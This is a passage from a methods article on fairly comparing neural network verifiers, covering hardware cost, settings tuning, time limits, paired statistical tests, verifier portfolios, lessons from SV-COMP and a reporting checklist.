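It could in other cases, and König describes the calculation as illustrative. Prices vary by provider and over time. The chosen GPU machine also has 32 virtual processors, which a GPU verifier may hardly use. A cheaper machine with the same GPU would have allowed the verifier more time.

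A comparison at equal cost must also choose between measuring the time for one answer and the number of answers per hour. König points out that a CPU-based tool can verify a separate instance on each core, while a GPU-based tool typically uses the whole GPU for one. On a 32-core machine, a tool that needs 320 seconds per instance on one core could finish 32 instances in about 320 seconds, an average of 10 seconds each, if memory allows. The competition runs one instance at a time, so such a tool would leave the other 31 cores idle. Running instances this way suits a user waiting for a single answer but understates how quickly the tool could check a whole test set.

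Energy is a third possible standard, and it does not depend on cloud prices. If a GPU machine draws 600 watts and a CPU machine draws 200, the same energy limit would let the CPU tool run three times as long. Energy is hard to measure, though, because a processor's rated power is only a rough guide to what it draws, and a fair figure would include memory, cooling and idle components. Newer chips also do more work per joule, so a tool tested on an old machine would look inefficient.

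A reasonable compromise is to run each tool on hardware its developers recommend, base the main comparison on equal cost, and publish running times with the exact machine used so that readers can recalculate costs at other prices. Researchers who can measure energy use should report it too.

A fair comparison should also state a memory limit. König allowed each CPU-based verifier 3 GB, and nnenum ran out of memory on 746 of 2,500 digit-classifier instances. With 30 GB it no longer ran out of memory, but it still timed out on 667 instances. The lower limit mainly changed why nnenum failed and had less effect on the number of failures.

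### Defaults, expert settings and equal tuning

Most verifiers have dozens of settings. König used the defaults throughout, reasoning that practitioners often run a tool as they find it and may not know how to tune it. This approach takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but it partly tests how well the developers chose their defaults. For example, α,β-CROWN's optional MILP stage made a large difference on small digit classifiers, and a comparison without it would understate what the verifier can do on them.

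In the competition, developers choose the settings for their own tools. The results show what each tool can achieve when experts configure it, but some teams put more effort into tuning than others. NeuralSAT's developers don't tune for individual benchmarks, while NNV's adapt their tool's approach to each one. Settings chosen on the test instances can also work well only because of quirks in those instances. In 2025, teams therefore had to choose their settings before the final test sets were public, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

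A comparison is most misleading when researchers tune their own method but run competing methods with default settings. An automated configurator tries many combinations of settings on a set of training instances and keeps those that work best. König, van Rijn and Hoos applied this approach to two MILP-based verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus, and cut their CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 and 10.3. Neither gain needed a new verification algorithm, so a fivefold speed-up over an untuned baseline may be due almost entirely to tuning.

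A single configuration may not be enough. One that König tested was 500 times faster than the default on one instance but timed out on another that the default solved. The researchers therefore built a portfolio of configurations, which together cover more instances than any one of them.

α,β-CROWN has more kinds of settings to choose, including the batch size, the number of gradient steps, the branching rule and whether to use MILP. Ladner and colleagues cite Kaulen and Hoos's *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026) on how complex it is to configure a modern verifier.

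The fairest way to compare methods is to tune every verifier with the same configurator and the same budget, on training instances that do not appear in the test. This takes a lot of computing time, because each trial runs the verifier on many instances. Someone also has to decide which settings the configurator may change, and developers usually know this better for their own tool than for others. If equal tuning is impractical, a paper can report both default and tuned results for every verifier. A lead that appears in both is unlikely to come from unequal tuning.

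### One long run instead of several short ones

The simplest way to avoid depending on one time limit is to run each verifier once, at the longest practical limit, and record how long each answer takes. A cactus plot can then show how many instances each verifier solves within every shorter limit.

For 200 instances, three verifiers and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the worst case is

$$200 \times 3 \times 1{,}000 = 600{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

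or about 167 machine-hours. The actual total is lower because solved instances finish early. If each verifier solved 160 of the 200 in an average of 20 seconds, all three would take 36 hours together, and 33 of those hours would go to timeouts.

In that example, separate runs at 10 and 100 seconds would add at most about 21% to the total. The main advantage of the long run is that it gives the result at every limit in between, including limits that readers care about but the researchers didn't consider. It also makes it harder for the researchers to see the results and then pick a limit that favors one tool. They can rule that out by naming their main limit in advance.

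Using a long run to estimate a tool's results under a shorter time limit understates them if the tool spends a fixed share of its limit on preparation. In the competition, the script that runs a tool receives the time limit along with the network and the property, so developers can make their tools behave this way.

A spot check can detect whether a tool adapts to its time limit. Researchers can rerun perhaps 30 random instances with a 100-second limit and compare the answers with those the long run had reached by 100 seconds. A few instances that finish close to 100 seconds may differ because running times vary slightly. If the tool solves many instances in the short runs that took it much longer in the long run, it adapts to the limit and needs a full set of short runs. Researchers should also repeat some runs at the long limit, because attacks start from random points and one run may find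 a counterexample where another times out.

Using the timeout predictor of Kaulen and colleagues to stop runs early could reduce the compute time of the long run. Early stopping is better suited to trial runs during development than to a final comparison, because the predictor must be trained separately for each verifier and might discard more of one tool's late answers than another's.

### Comparing verifiers on the same instances

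Suppose verifiers A and B run on the same 200 instances. A alone solves 12 of them, B alone solves 5, and on the other 183 either both succeed or both fail. A leads by 7 instances, or 3.5 percentage points, on this set, but researchers usually want to claim that A would also do better on other instances of the same kind.

Only the 17 instances on which the tools differ show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 17 would be as likely to favour B as A, like a coin toss. The chance that one of the tools would win at least 12 of the 17 is

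$$p = \frac{2}{2^{17}} \sum_{k=12}^{17} \binom{17}{k} = \frac{18{,}804}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Equally good verifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the lead is weak evidence that one verifier is better. A split of 13 to 4 would give $p \approx 0.049$, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

An interval is more informative than the $p$-value because it also shows how large the difference could be. An approximate 95% interval for A's lead runs from $-0.5$ to 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and a large one.

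Pairing the results by instance makes the comparison much more precise. If A solved 150 instances and B solved 143, A's lead of 3.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 8.7 points if the results were treated as coming from separate sets of instances. With pairing, the margin is 4 points, because pairing removes the variation that comes from some instances being hard for both tools.

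The test needs results for each instance, but totals are sometimes enough to show that a lead is weak. On challenging_certified_training, α,β-CROWN solved 38 instances and Vibecheck solved 33. The most favorable possibility for α,β-CROWN is that it solved every instance Vibecheck did and five more. Even that 5 to 0 split gives $p = 0.0625$, so this benchmark alone cannot establish at the usual threshold that α,β-CROWN is better on such instances.

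On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck solved 111. These totals alone don't show whether the lead is statistically significant, because that depends on how many instances each verifier solved that the other missed. If Vibecheck solved nothing that α,β-CROWN missed, the split would be 12 to 0 and $p$ would be about 0.0005. If α,β-CROWN alone solved 40 and Vibecheck alone solved 28, the lead would be the same but $p$ would be about 0.18. The actual split is in the competition's result files.

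The test assumes independent instances, but instances that share a network tend to be hard or easy together. With 100 images from each of two networks, a small $p$ supports a claim about other images on those two networks. A claim about networks in general needs many networks, with each treated as one observation, for example by comparing the two rates on each network.

Testing many pairs of tools also produces false alarms. Thirteen tools form 78 pairs, and even if all the tools were equally good, we would expect up to about four pairs to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing in advance which comparisons to test or by using a stricter threshold.

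### Why the top-ranked tool may not be the best choice

A ranking by solved instances doesn't show whether the lower-ranked tools solve the same instances as the winner or different ones. To find out, König tested 79 image classifiers from published work, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10. Each of the eight complete verifiers tried to verify 100 images on every network it could handle. The main experiment used a radius of 0.012, about 3/255, and König repeated it at eight other radii. The runs took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

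König calculated each verifier's marginal contribution, the number of instances that it solved and no other tool did. If $s(V)$ is the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set $V$ solved, the marginal contribution of verifier $v$ is

$$s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}).$$

For the three GPU-based tools on the ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per dataset, the results were:

| Verifier | Digits: solved | Digits: solved by no other | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: solved by no other |
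|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| At least one | 2,308 | | 2,364 | |

α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, yet its marginal contribution was zero. MN-BaB and BaDNB together solved everything that it solved and another 61 instances. A user who could give each tool an hour would therefore have done better with those two than with the top-ranked tool alone.

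A verifier with a low marginal contribution isn't necessarily superfluous, because the score depends on which other tools take part. Two nearly identical verifiers would both get zero, however good they were. König therefore also reports the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. For counts of solved instances, this amounts to giving each instance one point and dividing it equally among the verifiers that solved it. By this measure, α,β-CROWN ranks first on the digit networks with 42% of the points, followed by MN-BaB with 39% and BaDNB with 19%.

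A portfolio exploits such differences by running several verifiers and taking the first answer. If verifiers A and B each get half of the time limit $T$, the portfolio beats A alone when B solves more instances that A misses within $T/2$ than A would solve in its second half. The second half of a long run usually brings few new answers, so adding B can help even if it solves only a few instances that A misses. Neurify solved 915 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances in an hour of CPU time, and VeriNet solved 841. With half an hour each, they solved 963 together.

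On the digit networks, a portfolio of VeriNet and nnenum solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet alone. A second verifier that solves no additional instances makes the result worse by taking time from the better one. Researchers should choose a portfolio on one set of networks and test it on another, because the best pair on the first set may lead partly by chance.

Some of the differences between verifiers in König's results have little to do with verification methods. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it could not read images stored in three dimensions, and BaDNB failed on others because of unsupported network structures or unexplained errors. Such failures matter to a user, but a developer might fix them quickly. The CIFAR-10 results mainly measure how well the tools find counterexamples. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU-based tool solved, only 102 were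 solved by a proof, so at least 148 of BaDNB's 250 unique successes must be refutations.

Wrong answers can distort a verifier's marginal contribution more than its total number of solved instances, because a false proof of an instance that no other verifier can settle counts as a unique success. Proofs that only one verifier produces therefore need the most careful checking.

König also analysed the results of the 2022 competition, where α,β-CROWN was much more dominant. In each of three groups of benchmarks, every instance that either of the other two GPU-based tools solved was also solved by another GPU-based tool. Marabou, which runs on CPUs, complemented α,β-CROWN better. On the convolutional and residual networks, it solved only 122 instances to α,β-CROWN's 312, but those 122 included 36 that no other tool solved.

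König attributes the difference between the two sets of results mainly to the competition's smaller and less varied benchmarks, which included 17 image classifiers. Settings may also have contributed, since developers chose the settings for their own tools in the competition, while König used the defaults. All these verifiers have changed since then, so the results are a poor guide to which one to use today. They still show that a user who picks a verifier by its overall rank may miss a better combination of verifiers.

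Portfolios can also make it unclear how much each component contributed. In Liao and colleagues' tests on the 5×100 digit classifier, for example, the initial 10-second run of α,β-CROWN accounts for 33 of Hybrid MILP's 77 percentage points. A paper on a combined tool should always report the result of each part.

### Practice in software verification

Researchers who verify ordinary software have held their own competition, SV-COMP, since 2012. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* describes an evaluation of 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks, under rules that differ from VNN-COMP's in several useful ways.

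Each run may use 15 minutes of CPU time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units, and all the machines have the same processor. CPU time is summed over all cores, so a tool that keeps all four busy reaches its limit in less than four minutes of clock time. This prevents a tool from gaining an advantage just by using more cores. A comparison of neural network verifiers could not use this rule unchanged, because CPU time does not include work done on a GPU. It would need a separate limit on GPU time, or a clock-time limit on a fixed machine.

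A program called BenchExec enforces the limits. It uses Linux control groups to count the CPU time and memory of a verifier and every process it starts, and it runs each tool in a container so that leftover files and processes cannot affect the next run. A simple timer in a script can miss processes that the verifier starts or fail to stop them. Researchers who run several CPU-based verifiers on one machine need this kind of isolation, because the tools would otherwise compete for memory and slow each other down.

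Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected answer, so the organizers can detect a false proof even if no other tool has found a violation. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct report of a violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. In both cases, answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than about 94% likely to be correct, nearly the same threshold as in VNN-COMP.

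In many categories, a verifier must also supply a witness, a file that helps an independent program called a validator check its answer. The verifier gets points for a correct answer only if a validator confirms it. In 2026 the organizers cut the validators' CPU time for proofs from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are easy to check. Proofs about programs with arrays or floating-point numbers still need no witness. Even so, these rules go well beyond current practice for neural networks, where competitors have to support only their refutations.

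SV-COMP ranks proofs and violations separately, in addition to its overall ranking. Doing the same would help when comparing neural network verifiers, because attacks find most counterexamples before the search begins. In Davis and Wu's tests of α,β-CROWN, for instance, PGD found the counterexample for every false property that the verifier solved, so only the proofs provided evidence of whether their lemmas improved the search.

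The SV-COMP organizers fix the set of tasks about two weeks before the training phase ends and drop any task that changes later. They archive the tools, tasks, results and witnesses, and require a licence that lets anyone rerun a tool and publish the results. Several neural network verifiers depend on commercial solvers, which can prevent other researchers from repeating a comparison. SV-COMP also runs combinations that mostly select and run existing verifiers, but leaves them out of its rankings so that they cannot win with other teams' work. Users can still see how well these combinations perform.

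### A checklist for papers

A paper that compares verifiers should report:

- how the researchers chose the instances, which ones they filtered out, and which tool they used as the filter
- the processor, GPU, number of cores and memory limit for each verifier, with the price or energy use if the machines differ
- the version and settings of every tool, who chose the settings, on which instances, and with how much tuning
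- the longest time limit, the full curve of solved instances up to that limit, and whether any tool adapts to the limit it receives
- separate counts of proofs, refutations, timeouts, memory failures and other errors
- the number of instances that each verifier alone solved, with a paired test or interval for the main comparison
- how the researchers checked the answers, and any contradictions they found
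- a file with the answer and running time of every verifier on every instance
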